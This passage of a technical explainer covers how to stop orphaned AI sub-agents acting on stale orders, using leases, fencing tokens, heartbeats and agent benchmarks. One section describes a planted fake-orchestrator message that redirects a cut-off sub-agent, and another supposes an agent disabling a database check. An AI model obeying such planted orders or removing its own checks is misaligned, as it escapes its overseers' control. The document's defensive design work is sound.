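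MCP handles tool servers on the user's own computer differently. The AI program shuts down such a server by closing its input channel, and can force it to end if it doesn't respond. If the AI program crashes, the operating system normally closes the channel. A well-designed server can detect this and exit without a cancellation message.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, is a protocol for agents that may come from different companies. In its 2025 versions, an agent that delegates a task can ask the other agent to cancel it, though the cancellation may fail. If the connection drops during updates, the delegating agent can reconnect and follow the task again. This makes recovery easier when the delegating agent comes back, but it doesn't stop the task if that agent never returns.

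In these versions, both protocols let work survive a lost connection and let developers decide how long an abandoned task may run. The railway standard S-4200 does set a limit, a shutdown after one hour, but BHP's drivers didn't know about it. If sub-agents had a similar rule, the people who rely on them would need to know about it.

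## Can a sub-agent tell that its instructions are out of date?

A sub-agent can tell only if the software around it supplies the evidence. A remote locomotive that has lost its radio link can still detect braking from the air flowing into the brake pipe. A sub-agent might get clues from elapsed time, missing replies or changes in the data it works on, but none of these reaches its language model automatically. In recent tests, agents often failed to check whether their information was current even when they could have.

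### What reaches the model

A language model runs only when the surrounding software calls it. At each call, the software sends it a block of text, the context, which contains the task, earlier messages and the results of any tools it has used. The model writes its next step from that text. An hour of silence from the orchestrator adds no text, so the context looks the same as it would after a second.

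The software can put the current time in the context, and training gives a model some idea of how long people take over a task. But *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) points out that a model has no access to its own speed or to the time it has spent on an answer. The same code might take 4 seconds to generate on one machine and 20 on another.

Agents miss changes in data for a similar reason. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes tool results as snapshots. In its example, an agent that maintains an online shop reads a file that sets the free-shipping threshold at 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent says no because its context still contains the old number.

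*Tracking State Footprints* divides the information in a system of agents among three places: each agent's own context and files, the orchestrator's plan, and outside systems such as databases. A cut-off sub-agent can still inspect the outside systems with its tools, but it usually can't read the orchestrator's plan. If the lawyer's correction reaches only the orchestrator, the sub-agent can't detect it. If someone also enters the correction in the customer database, the sub-agent can find it there, much as a remote locomotive can detect a change through the brake pipe.

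### Do agents notice that time has passed?

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces TicToc, a test built from 1,864 conversations between a user and an agent. Each ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier result or by looking again. The topics range from stock prices, which change in seconds, to published regulations. The researchers made three versions of each conversation, with different time gaps before the last question, and asked people whether the agent should look again. They kept the 3,016 cases with clear answers.

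Without timestamps, the best of the 18 models tested scored just over 55%, where random guessing gets 50%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. The timestamps made most models look things up more often, including when people thought it unnecessary. Models also looked things up more in longer conversations, which suggests that they used the number of messages as a rough substitute for time.

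A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and extra training greatly improved several small open models.

Those models are now old, and newer ones are better at using timestamps to tell how much time has passed. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three recent models how long 23 finished jobs had taken. With the normal record in its context, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without timestamps and other clues, they were off by a factor of about 5.4, and those of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by about 2.6. Much of the error for the two OpenAI models came from short questions. In Garikaparthi's tests, the older GPT-4o had estimated 30 seconds for jobs that ran for ten minutes.

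A model that can read a clock may still miss a time limit. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told agents how long to work. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. In one run, Fable had 75 seconds for a hard question but thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock. It treated that check as the start and answered after 15 minutes. A sub-agent told to stop after two minutes without contact could make the same mistake, so running the timer outside the model would be safer.

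Neither study tests the loss of an orchestrator. In TicToc the user and the agent stay in contact throughout, and AgentTime measures only how well agents judge and control their own running time.

### Do agents notice that their data has changed?

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) changed a record after an agent had read it but before the agent acted on it. In one set of 16 tasks, Claude Opus 5 had to book a clinic appointment whose location changed partway through. The agent could have checked the original page again. The agent succeeded in none of the tasks when the software showed nothing extra, two when the software showed a reminder and a link to the record, and 15 when the software showed the new location.

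The results were different for insurance claims, where the limit on a payment changed. Opus 5 checked the policy again without a reminder and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one right by itself and nine when the software displayed the current policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got none right by itself and five with the policy displayed.

The wording of the tasks may explain part of Opus 5's improvement. The insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions contained nothing similar. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of this difference, but an orchestrator could take the simple precaution of telling the sub-agent to send "the terms in force at the time of sending" instead of just "the new terms".

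Liu and colleagues compared several ways to handle a changed file. In 40 tasks, an agent read a file containing a false fact, and they corrected the file immediately afterwards. The table shows how many questions each model then answered correctly.

| What the software did after the change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Told the agent that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
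| Made the agent view the exact changes before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Updated the old text, or removed it and required a fresh reading | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models answered every question correctly when the false fact was never there, so the old text caused the errors. A warning helped, but still left 9 to 17 wrong answers out of 40. A message such as "contact with the orchestrator has been lost" might also be too weak by itself, since it would give the sub-agent even less information.

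The method in the last row worked because the software could detect every change to the files. Changes in an outside database may produce no signal. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) argues that the only way for an agent to establish whether its information is valid in that case is to check the live source when it needs the information. Each check takes time and costs money, so the agent has to decide when one is worthwhile. For customer notices, a database lookup before each one would cost very little compared with sending the wrong terms.

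Even when new evidence is in its context, a model may not recognize what that evidence affects. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later fact invalidates an earlier one without directly contradicting it. Models often accepted outdated assumptions in the questions they were asked. Similarly, a sub-agent might read that the company has moved to another state and fail to realize that the company's contract terms no longer comply with the law. These experiments all change the facts around an agent, but none removes its orchestrator.

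### What happens when messages go missing?

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a broken link. They ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times and blocked, delayed or altered messages. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in a failed task. Among the failures with complete records, about one in five gave no immediate sign of trouble. When only part of a message arrived, that share rose to 76.2%, presumably because the remainder still looked like a normal message.

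The arrangement of the agents mattered much more than the choice of model. A flat arrangement succeeded in 53.0% of runs with faults, compared with about 3% for both a chain and a hierarchy. It did better mainly because it gave later agents another path to the information they needed. Switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed cases, while switching models rescued at most 4.5%. This supports the railway's use of a second channel. But the experiments left out faults in the controller's first message to the team, and they interfered with individual messages without removing the orchestrator.

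*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents recover from several other kinds of fault. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a series of calculations in which each step used the previous result, and introduced five kinds of fault through the prompt, with 30 runs for each. It then repeated the test with the same calculations presented as a loan approval.

| Fault | Correct final answers, arithmetic | Correct final answers, loan approval |
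|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| The assignment is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| False information enters the context | 0% | 0% |
| Sub-agents give conflicting results | 0% | 0% |
| The agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

Retrying can fix a tool failure, but it didn't fix any of the last three faults. The fault was still in the prompt, so the agent repeated its error, and retrying only delayed the discovery of the fault. A stale instruction would probably have the same effect as false information in the context. If a program restarts the third sub-agent with its original task, the sub-agent will probably send the same wrong notices.

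The zeros are less striking than they look, because a wrong value early in a chain of calculations will spoil the answer unless the agent corrects it. In a more informative follow-up test, the model had permission to correct errors. It recovered from 67% of the hidden faults when it also had a trusted copy of the earlier value, but from only 8% when it didn't. Without something reliable to compare with, the model seldom detected the error.

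*OrchestraBench* doesn't test the loss of an orchestrator either. A single Claude agent performed all the steps, and the prompt simulated the faults.

### Limiting how long agents can use old data

Another approach limits how far an agent can go with old data, whether or not it notices the problem. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) adapts a method that computer processors use to keep their copies of data consistent. A central service holds the official version of each shared document. When one agent changes a document, the service marks the other agents' copies as invalid, and they must fetch the new version before using the document again. The design also limits how many steps an agent may take on an old version.

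Parakhin checked the rules with a program that explores every possible sequence of events. With three agents, one document and a limit of three steps, it found no violations in about 2,400 states. But the published rule for reading a document doesn't check the number of steps, so other parts of the software would apparently have to enforce the limit. Parakhin also ran simulations, mainly to measure how much text the method sends. It sent 84% to 95% less than giving every agent every document at each step. Neither the check nor the simulations used a live language model.

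The design assumes that the central service never crashes or loses its connection, which excludes the failure at issue here. If it did, its warnings would stop, and a cut-off agent would keep treating its old copy as valid. A step limit could still work if the agent's own software counted the steps, but it would be a poor substitute for a clock because a sub-agent that waits an hour for one slow tool has taken only one step.

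The service also has to handle agents that don't respond. If an agent with permission to change a document doesn't finish within 30 seconds, the service treats it as crashed and discards its work. Parakhin found that this sometimes discarded valid changes on slow cloud machines, where answers could take more than 20 seconds.

### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment appears to cut off a sub-agent, change what it should do, and then measure what it does. *MA-Mesh* (2026) describes a test that abruptly kills selected agents mid-task, but not one that also changes the instructions. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), users withdraw or replace their goals, but they tell the agent, so it is never cut off.

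*Revisable by Design* (2026) changes or cancels an agent's order partway through a task and compares several responses, including ignoring the change and carrying on. It scores the emails, bookings and payments that result. An agent that ignores a change acts the same way as one that never received it and kept going, so this response can show how much harm an agent does by continuing to follow its last order, but not whether a cut-off agent would have stopped by itself.

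A direct test could use the contract example with simulated customers. Suppose the third sub-agent sends a notice every 30 seconds. Researchers would cut its contact with the orchestrator at a random point and, in half the runs, change the correct terms at the same time. In those runs, they would count the wrong notices sent each minute. In the other half, they would count how often the sub-agent stopped needlessly.

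Researchers should repeat the test with different additions to the sub-agent's context: nothing, the current time, a warning that contact has been lost, or access to a page showing the approved terms. They should also vary why the orchestrator isn't responding, so that it has crashed in some runs and is only slow in others.

The results would need to be compared with those of a simple program. In the runs where the terms change, a sub-agent that never checks sends 20 wrong notices in ten minutes, while a program that always stops after five minutes without contact sends ten. The sub-agent's judgment is useful only if it results in fewer wrong notices than the program sends, without many more needless stops.

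### Should a sub-agent guess what its orchestrator would want?

The argument for relying on judgment is that a capable sub-agent may understand the purpose of its task, not just its wording. Opus 5 rechecked the insurance policy without a reminder. Chen and colleagues also had agents choose how to handle ten tasks with missing or misleading labels. A program that followed the labels got none right, while Sonnet 4.6 read the descriptions and got all ten. This is weak evidence of judgment, though, because a simple program that compared the words in the descriptions also got all ten.

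A sub-agent may instead guess wrong and act confidently on its guess. Reid and colleagues list wrong assumptions about other agents' knowledge and goals among six main ways multi-agent systems fail. The ambiguous assignments in *OrchestraBench* give a rough idea of the risk. The model recovered in only 30% of the arithmetic runs, and the other two Claude models tested recovered in 10% and 20%.

The simple rule for holding an order can also apply to guesses. If a wrong guess does as much harm as a stale order, a sub-agent should act on its guess only when the chance of being wrong is less than S/H, the harm from stopping divided by the harm from a stale order. With a 70% chance of being wrong, only the sub-agent assigning callers to nurses, with an assumed ratio of 0.9, should act. The one editing the database would have to be right more than 80% of the time, and the one sending notices more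 than 99%. Real tasks may be easier or harder to guess than these arithmetic problems.

A cut-off sub-agent may correctly infer that the company wants to send lawful, accurate notices, but it can't infer that the lawyer found an error at noon unless it can see the error too. If it notices something odd in the new terms, deciding to pause is much easier than working out the correct replacement. A designer could therefore let the sub-agent use its judgment to stop earlier than its orders require, but not to continue longer or write new terms.

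This restriction would also keep the sub-agent fairly predictable, like a remote unit holding its last order. If every cut-off sub-agent acted on its own interpretation of the orchestrator's goals, a replacement orchestrator would have to investigate each one before giving it new work.

### When a false orchestrator makes contact

A cut-off sub-agent may also receive a message from someone pretending to be its orchestrator. An attacker could hide a message in a document or email, announcing that the orchestrator is back and that the remaining notices should go out. The message would enter the sub-agent's context as text, like a real order. The sub-agent would have reason to expect such a message and no working link to check it with.

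There appears to be no published test of this attack on cut-off sub-agents, but there is evidence that orchestrators can be deceived about their sub-agents. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave orchestrators a choice of four sub-agents, one of which had a harmful goal. Some tests swapped the labels showing whether a sub-agent's model came from the same family as the orchestrator's. This nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the harmful sub-agent's response. When another sub-agent contradicted the harmful advice, orchestrators still acted on it in 72% of cases on average. Of the three defenses tested, hiding the labels helped most consistently.

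The results cover 27,826 runs on 16 systems, so they are unlikely to reflect a quirk of one model. They suggest that a name in a message offers little protection, although a sub-agent might treat claims about its orchestrator differently. Like LOCOTROL with its brake pipe test, a sub-agent's software could require more than a name, such as proof of the sender's identity, before passing an order to the model.

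An old orchestrator that had paused and then resumed could prove its identity and still send outdated orders, so the software would also need to establish which orchestrator was currently in charge.

The sub-agent sending notices could safely accept an unconfirmed order to stop, because a false one would only delay some letters. It should not accept an unconfirmed order to resume or change the terms. The advice line would need a different rule, because an attacker could use a false order to stop it and leave callers waiting without a nurse.

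## What can stop a sub-agent that no message reaches?

A sub-agent that no message reaches will still stop if its permission to act expires, or if the system it is changing rejects its requests. Expiring permission is the nearest software equivalent of a train's brake pipe. The brakes stay off only while the pipe holds its pressure, and a sub-agent can be set up to act only while someone keeps renewing its permission. Some agent systems rely instead on a timer inside the orchestrator, but that timer stops if the orchestrator crashes.

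### Heartbeats and false alarms

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for how agents report their condition, has each agent declare how often it will send a heartbeat. If the server receives no heartbeat or other message from the agent for 2.5 of those intervals, it marks the agent unreachable and notifies whoever is watching. That wait allows for one lost heartbeat and some delay in the next.

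A shorter time-out detects failures sooner but raises more false alarms. Suppose an agent sends a heartbeat every 20 seconds and the network randomly loses 1% of heartbeats.

| Time-out | Lost heartbeats it tolerates | Silence before the alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 intervals | None | 30 seconds | About 43 a day |
| 2.5 intervals | One | 50 seconds | About three a week |
| 3.5 intervals | Two | 70 seconds | About one every eight months |

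Real networks often lose messages in bursts, as a train does in a tunnel, so the last two rows are optimistic. A network fault lasting two minutes would set off all three alarms.

These heartbeats travel from the agent to a server and help the server find dead agents. An orphaned sub-agent instead needs a monitor on its own side that checks for heartbeats from the orchestrator. The monitor must also be able to stop the sub-agent when those heartbeats cease, not just raise an alarm.

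In Bernstein's *ADR-005* (2026), a design document for a system that runs several coding agents at once, the orchestrator kills any agent whose heartbeat goes stale and puts its tasks back in the queue. It also kills any agent that has run for 30 minutes. Both checks would presumably stop if the orchestrator crashed. However, each agent receives only one to three tasks and exits when it finishes them, so an orphaned agent would normally end by itself unless it got stuck.

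Bernstein's developers chose short-lived agents after studying a project in which a language model managed a team of 12 agents. When the manager stopped working, the whole system stalled. One agent posted 283 messages, mostly reports that it had nothing to do, and used about 50,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) without producing any code.

### Permission that expires

A lease is permission to act that expires at a set time unless someone renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the method for computers that keep copies of files from a shared server. When a computer fetches a file, it also gets a lease of, say, ten seconds. During that time it can use its copy without asking the server, and the server won't let anyone change the file without the computer's approval. If the computer has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for the lease to run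 out and then allows the change. Neither side has to contact the other, because both can tell from a clock when the permission ended.

The Andrew file system instead relied on its server to send each computer a message when a file had changed. If contact failed, the server allowed the change anyway, and the computer could continue using its old copy until it next checked, up to ten minutes later. An agent system that depends on cancellation messages has the same weakness, and may not have a regular check to limit the delay.

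Short leases need more frequent renewal, but the added traffic can be small. The computer in Gray and Cheriton's measurements opened or looked up files 0.864 times a second, and without leases it would have had to check with the server every time. With a ten-second lease, one check also covered nearly nine later uses, which cut this traffic to about 10% of what it would have been without leases. The server's total traffic was 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. Renewing a sub-agent's lease every 20 seconds would take 180 short messages an hour, which ordinary software could handle without calling the language model.

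The holder has to stop slightly before the issuer considers the lease over. Gray and Cheriton calculate the usable time as:

usable time = lease term - delivery time - allowance for clock error

If the delivery time and the allowance add up to half a second, a 60-second lease gives the sub-agent 59.5 seconds. If the issuer's clock runs fast or the sub-agent's runs slow, the sub-agent may keep acting after the issuer has given the permission to someone else. The opposite clock errors only make the sub-agent stop or renew earlier than necessary.

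A lease stops a cut-off sub-agent only if the sub-agent can't renew it alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a worker renews its own lease while it makes progress, and the scheduler may reassign the work if the renewals stop. This handles a crashed worker, but a healthy sub-agent whose orchestrator has failed could keep renewing its lease indefinitely. To prevent that, the orchestrator or a person would have to approve each renewal.

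### A write that outlives its lease

Suppose the sub-agent that edits the customer database has a 60-second lease, which the orchestrator renews every 20 seconds. The sub-agent's software checks the lease before starting each write. Contact fails just after a renewal.

| Second | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The last renewal arrives, then contact fails |
| 20 | The next renewal doesn't arrive |
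| 40 | Another renewal doesn't arrive |
| 59 | The software finds the lease still valid and starts a 15-second write |
| 60 | The lease expires |
| 74 | The write finishes |

The software followed its rule, but the change took effect 14 seconds after the permission ended. Starting no writes after about second 44 would avoid this only if every write were guaranteed to finish within 15 seconds.

*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) explains why the sub-agent can't solve the problem by checking again just before it writes. A program can freeze between the check and the write, for example while it clears unused memory. Such pauses have sometimes lasted several minutes, and the database HBase once had this kind of bug. The network can also delay a request after the program sends it. In one incident at GitHub, messages took about 90 seconds to arrive. With that delay, a write sent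 at second 59 would reach the customer database at second 149.

The database should therefore check the lease itself when it makes the change permanent. Many databases can group edits into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. In the example, the database would check at second 74, find that the lease had expired at second 60, and discard the whole transaction. A check when the request arrived, at second 59, would have passed because the lease was still valid.

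If the sub-agent instead made 15 separate edits of one second each, the database would accept at most the first and refuse the rest. That would leave the accounts partly updated, and someone would have to clean them up.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking an agent's authority at every privileged action instead of only at the start of its task, particularly after handoffs, delays and retries. This would catch an agent that started its next write at second 75. If an action takes 15 seconds, it also matters when during the action the check happens.

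### When a second editor starts work

Suppose a replacement orchestrator waits for the old lease to expire, then starts a new editor at second 61 with the lawyer's corrected terms. The new editor finishes updating an account at second 70. If the database checks nothing, the first editor's write takes effect at second 74 and restores the old terms.

Checking the lease's expiry time would prevent this if the database's clock were right. A fencing token, a number that rises each time the lease service grants permission, can prevent it without a clock. The editor includes its token with every write. In Kleppmann's example, the first holder has token 33 and the second has token 34. Here, the database would record 34 when it accepted the second editor's update. When the first editor's write was due to take effect four seconds later, the database would reject it because its token was lower.

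If the second editor were still reading the account at second 74, the database might not yet have received a token above 33, so it would accept the old write. The second editor could then keep working from outdated data. The replacement orchestrator can prevent this by registering token 34 with the database before the second editor reads anything.

This can also stop an orphan without replacing it. An employee who can reach the database, but not the sub-agent, could register token 34 without starting another editor. The database would then refuse everything the first editor sent. Similarly, a train driver lowers the pressure in the brake pipe when the radio can't reach the remote unit.

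If nobody issues a higher token, the first editor still holds the highest one and can keep writing. A system that uses fencing tokens therefore also needs leases that expire.

Jarmak stresses that the check belongs at the database, or at a gateway that every write must pass through. The scheduler is the wrong place because its record of active workers may be inaccurate. A write with a current token can still be wrong. If the replacement orchestrator had missed the lawyer's correction, the second editor could write the wrong terms with a valid token.

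Google's Chubby, a service that lets programs claim exclusive use of a resource, has used the same method. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes adding it to an existing system that writes to a file server with just two statements and one extra number in each write request. One statement claims exclusive use, and the other, in the file server, refuses a write whose number is too low. Hazelcast, a platform for sharing data between computers, now offers a lock that issues fencing tokens, but the service receiving the write still has to check them.

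Some services that Google's programs used couldn't make this check. For those, Chubby can wait up to a minute after a lock's holder disappears before giving the lock to anyone else. In the example, the second editor would have to wait until second 120, well after the first editor's write finished. But a request held up for 90 seconds would arrive at second 149, when the second editor could already have the lock. Burrows calls this waiting period imperfect but easier to adopt.

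Numbering orchestrators can also help a sub-agent tell which one is in charge. Each new orchestrator would get a higher number than the last, and the sub-agent's software would ignore orders with a lower number than the highest it had seen. It would therefore ignore an old orchestrator that resumed after a pause, but only once the new one had contacted the sub-agent.

### Outside services and actions already taken

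The sub-agent that sends notices may use a mailing company's service. The customer can't add a fencing check to that company's software, but the service normally requires a credential, a digital pass that shows who is making the request. If the credential expires after five minutes and only the orchestrator can obtain another, the service will start rejecting the sub-agent's requests within five minutes of losing contact, whatever the sub-agent does.

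*LeaseGuard* (2026), a system that controls what agents with high-level permissions can do, uses much narrower credentials. Each one expires quickly, works once, and covers a single operation on a single resource. The protection applies only to actions that pass through LeaseGuard's own connections, so an agent that can run privileged commands directly can bypass it. The evidence comes from artificial tests with two small language models, so it provides little information about reliability in daily use.

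Even a single-use credential may not prevent a repeated action. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that retry or restart and get a new credential for something they have already done. If the third sub-agent sent a notice but crashed before recording it, it might get a new credential and send the notice again, having used each credential only once.

CapLease keeps a lasting record of whether someone's approval for a particular action has been used. In its developers' tests, it prevented duplicate approvals, and so did a simpler server ledger that kept equally complete records. This suggests that the record mattered more than the design of the credential. To prevent duplicate notices as well, the receiving service has to recognize a repeated request.

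Expiry can't undo an action that has already left the system. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which a user authorizes two payments and a coordinator assigns one to each of two workers:

1. Worker B makes its payment.
2. Worker A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The coordinator times out, assumes that A is dead and treats A's payment as unused.
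4. The coordinator gives the unused payment to B, which makes it.
5. A's original payment goes through late.

The user authorized two payments, and three have gone out. The coordinator wrongly treated a time-out as proof that nothing had happened. In Zhu and Wang's design, A's payment stays reserved until there is reliable evidence of whether it went through. If no evidence ever appears, the system can write the payment off but can't reuse it.

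The same problem arises if the sub-agent uploads 5,000 notices to the mailing service in one batch, because the service may keep sending them after the credential expires. To stop them, someone with a valid credential would have to cancel the batch, which is possible only if the service offers a way to do so.

Zhu and Wang's approach suggests limiting how much a cut-off sub-agent can do, as well as how long it can act. In their system, a group of agents that loses contact can use only the budget it already holds. They show that two such groups can't safely share one remaining payment, because neither can tell whether the other has used it. A sub-agent with an allowance of 20 notices, sending one every 30 seconds, would run out after ten minutes. This limit would work even if every clock were wrong, as long as a gateway outside the sub-agent counted the notices.

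### Sub-agents with sub-agents of their own

Stopping one sub-agent may not stop the others it started. Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator pass a shutdown signal to all its sub-agents. That works for a planned shutdown, but an orchestrator that crashes can't send the signal. They also recommend time limits on every agent, and caps on the number of agents and the resources they use.

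Time limits can add up if each agent sets a new one. Suppose every sub-agent gets 30 minutes from the moment it starts. If one starts a helper at minute 29, the work can continue until minute 59. If this happens at each of five levels, the default maximum in OpenClaw, the last helper can run until minute 146.

An inherited deadline prevents this. If the original job must end at 3:00, a sub-agent can give its helper until 2:50 but not until 3:10. Zhu and Wang describe an existing type of credential that enforces such a rule. Its holder can create a more limited version for a helper, with the same or a shorter lifetime. This doesn't require contacting the original issuer, so the rule still holds after the orchestrator has gone. If the deadline is a fixed time of day, the machines' clocks must agree, but if it is passed on as the number of minutes left, they only need to run at about the same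 speed.

The software that runs the agents can also end a sub-agent when its parent ends. Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* describes how this works in Temporal, a system that manages long-running processes called workflows. If a parent workflow finishes, fails or times out, Temporal by default terminates any child workflows that are still running. A developer can instead have Temporal send them a cancellation request, which gives them a chance to clean up, or let them keep running. OpenClaw, by contrast, lets sub-agents continue when their orchestrator times out.

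Temporal keeps its records on a service separate from the programs that do the work, so the rule doesn't depend on the parent's program surviving. But a crash doesn't necessarily close the parent workflow, because Temporal can continue it on another machine. If no other machine is available, the parent may stay open and its children may keep running. A developer can cover that case by setting a time limit on the parent.

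Operating systems have similar features for programs on a single machine. A Linux program can be set to receive a signal that ends it when its parent ends, though this doesn't automatically cover programs it starts. Windows can put a group of programs into a "job" and end them all if the orchestrator crashes. Jido's default of stopping a sub-agent when its parent dies works on the same principle. None of these rules stops a sub-agent if the orchestrator has only frozen.

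AnovaX (Sinha, 2026), a voice assistant that controls a desktop computer, sets a time limit for each type of agent. An agent that reads the clock gets two seconds, one that types gets 30 and one that plans a smaller task gets 45. No agent may run for more than 60 seconds. A timer checks all the running agents every half second and marks any that have exceeded their limits as "killed".

The timer, the orchestrator and the agents all belong to one Python program. If that program crashes, they stop together, so no agent becomes an orphan. If it freezes, the timer may freeze too. Python has no standard way to force a thread, one part of a running program, to stop. An agent marked "killed" might therefore continue typing for a while, as a script in Cursor kept running after the screen showed "Cancelled". Any application the agent had already opened would also stay open.

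Caps limit the damage when the other measures fail. By default, OpenClaw runs at most eight sub-agents at once, and no more than five per agent. It also does not start more when 50 finished results are waiting for delivery. If an orchestrator stopped collecting results, the backlog could therefore block new sub-agents, but those already running would continue.

### Where the timer runs

The mechanisms differ mainly in what must keep working for them to take effect. In the table, "cooperates" means that the software around the sub-agent's language model applies the rule correctly.

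| Mechanism | Where the timer or check runs | Works after the orchestrator crashes? | Needs the sub-agent to cooperate? | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat time-out in the orchestrator | Orchestrator | No | No, if the orchestrator can kill it | Sub-agents on a machine it can't reach |
| Lease checked by the sub-agent | Sub-agent's machine | Yes | Yes | A write already under way |
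| Lease or credential checked by the resource | Resource | Yes | No | A notice already sent |
| Fencing token | Resource | Yes, once someone issues a higher number | No | An orphan nobody has replaced or blocked |
| Allowance | Gateway to the resource | Yes | No | Actions within the allowance |
| Inherited deadline | Sub-agent's machine or the resource | Yes | Yes, unless the resource checks it | An outside service that has already accepted the work |
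| Parent-child rule | Operating system or agent software | Usually | No | A sub-agent whose parent has frozen |

The checks at the resource are the most dependable way to stop the database edits, because they still work if both the orchestrator and the sub-agent misbehave. They can't stop the document search if it only reads files that need no permission. A time limit on its process and a spending cap would be enough for that search.

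A second channel is independent only if it still works after a fault that breaks the first. A separate "stop" message sent over the same network as ordinary orders will fail when that network does. On Sherman Hill, the same descent appears to have disabled both the brake pipe and the radio, which had looked independent. A company might similarly run its orchestrator and its lease service on one machine, where a single crash would stop both.

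Losing the lease service doesn't always end the permission either. In Chubby, the official timer for each lease runs on a main server. If that server dies, the timer stops until the other servers elect a replacement, which in effect extends the lease. Burrows explains that this is safe for Chubby because the new main server takes the old leases into account before resuming normal service. For an orphaned sub-agent, a longer lease would mean more time to act on old orders. Writing a fixed expiry time into the lease avoids this, because the database can check that time against its own clock without contacting the lease service.

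Chubby's clients also keep their own, more cautious timers. Each lease usually lasts 12 seconds, and if a client's timer runs out, the client pauses its requests and warns the program that uses it. It then waits up to 45 seconds for contact to return before it gives up. Most elections in Chubby take a few seconds, though some have taken 30, so the wait prevents many needless shutdowns. A sub-agent could similarly stop starting new edits when its lease expired, and end its task only if contact didn't return.

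Chubby normally runs on five servers, at least three of which must be working. Google places them so that one fault is unlikely to affect them all, and keeps the backups in a different building. A company with three sub-agents may not need that much equipment, but it can at least run the database's lease check on a different machine from the orchestrator.

The company also has to decide what the database does when it can't complete the check. A broken brake pipe applies the brakes, and a database could similarly refuse every write whose lease it can't verify. It's easy to accidentally build a check that allows actions when it can't run. In one of Jarmak's own systems, a check was supposed to block each code change until someone had reproduced the fault that the change was meant to fix. The check stopped blocking changes when a program it needed was missing.

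The sub-agent also must not be able to turn the check off. If it has administrator rights over the database, it could remove the check while trying to fix what looks like an ordinary error. To test this, the company could give the sub-agent its normal permissions, switch off the orchestrator's machine just after a renewal, and see whether the database accepts any writes after second 60.

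## What is a safe stop for an agent halfway through a task?

A sub-agent has stopped safely if the systems it was changing can stay as they are without causing harm, and if someone can find out exactly what it did. A stationary train is safe once its brakes will hold without power or further attention. A stopped program has no comparable risk of rolling away, so its own condition matters much less than what it has left in the database and sent to customers.

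### The three sub-agents stopped midway

Suppose the new cancellation terms affect 1,000 customers, and contact with the orchestrator fails about halfway through the job.

The document search loses very little, because another agent can continue from its list of results or start again.

The database editor has updated 600 accounts, so the company now has customers on two sets of terms, which may be tolerable for a day. It is worse if the sub-agent stopped partway through an account, having changed the notice period but not the cancellation fee, because no contract contains that combination. The sub-agent may also have locked the account while editing it, which keeps other programs out until something releases the lock.

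The sub-agent sending the notices has sent 400 and has 599 left. It also sent the request for one more but stopped before a reply came. If the notices follow the same order as the edits, about 200 customers are on new terms they haven't been told about. Both sub-agents could stop cleanly and still leave the company with this problem.

The orchestrator could reduce the risk by setting the new terms to take effect a month later. Stopping at any point would then do little harm until that date.

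### Transactions and sagas

If the sub-agent makes all its changes to an account in one transaction and stops before finishing it, the database discards the changes and releases the locks once it detects that the sub-agent has disconnected. If the sub-agent has frozen but is still connected, the account may stay locked until a time-out cancels the transaction.

Putting all 1,000 accounts into one transaction would prevent a mixture of terms, but it could lock them for the whole job. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting long jobs into a series of small transactions. Either the whole series finishes, or compensating transactions amend the part that did. Here, each account's update would be one transaction, and its compensating transaction would restore the old terms.

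The drawback is that other programs can read the result of each step as soon as it finishes. If the billing program charges someone the new cancellation fee before the compensation runs, restoring the old terms doesn't refund the fee.

Transactions can also cover several systems. In the usual method, two-phase commit, a coordinator asks every system to prepare its change, then tells them all to complete it. A system that loses the coordinator after preparing its change can't safely complete or drop it, so its data stay locked. That is a serious weakness if the coordinator is an orchestrator that may disappear.

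Sagas are harder to use with agents because developers can't predict every step an agent will take. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that deals with this by logging each tool call. If a step fails and neither a retry nor an alternative works, the software goes backwards through the log and runs the opposite of each action, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Developers can specify these pairs, or a language model can choose them.

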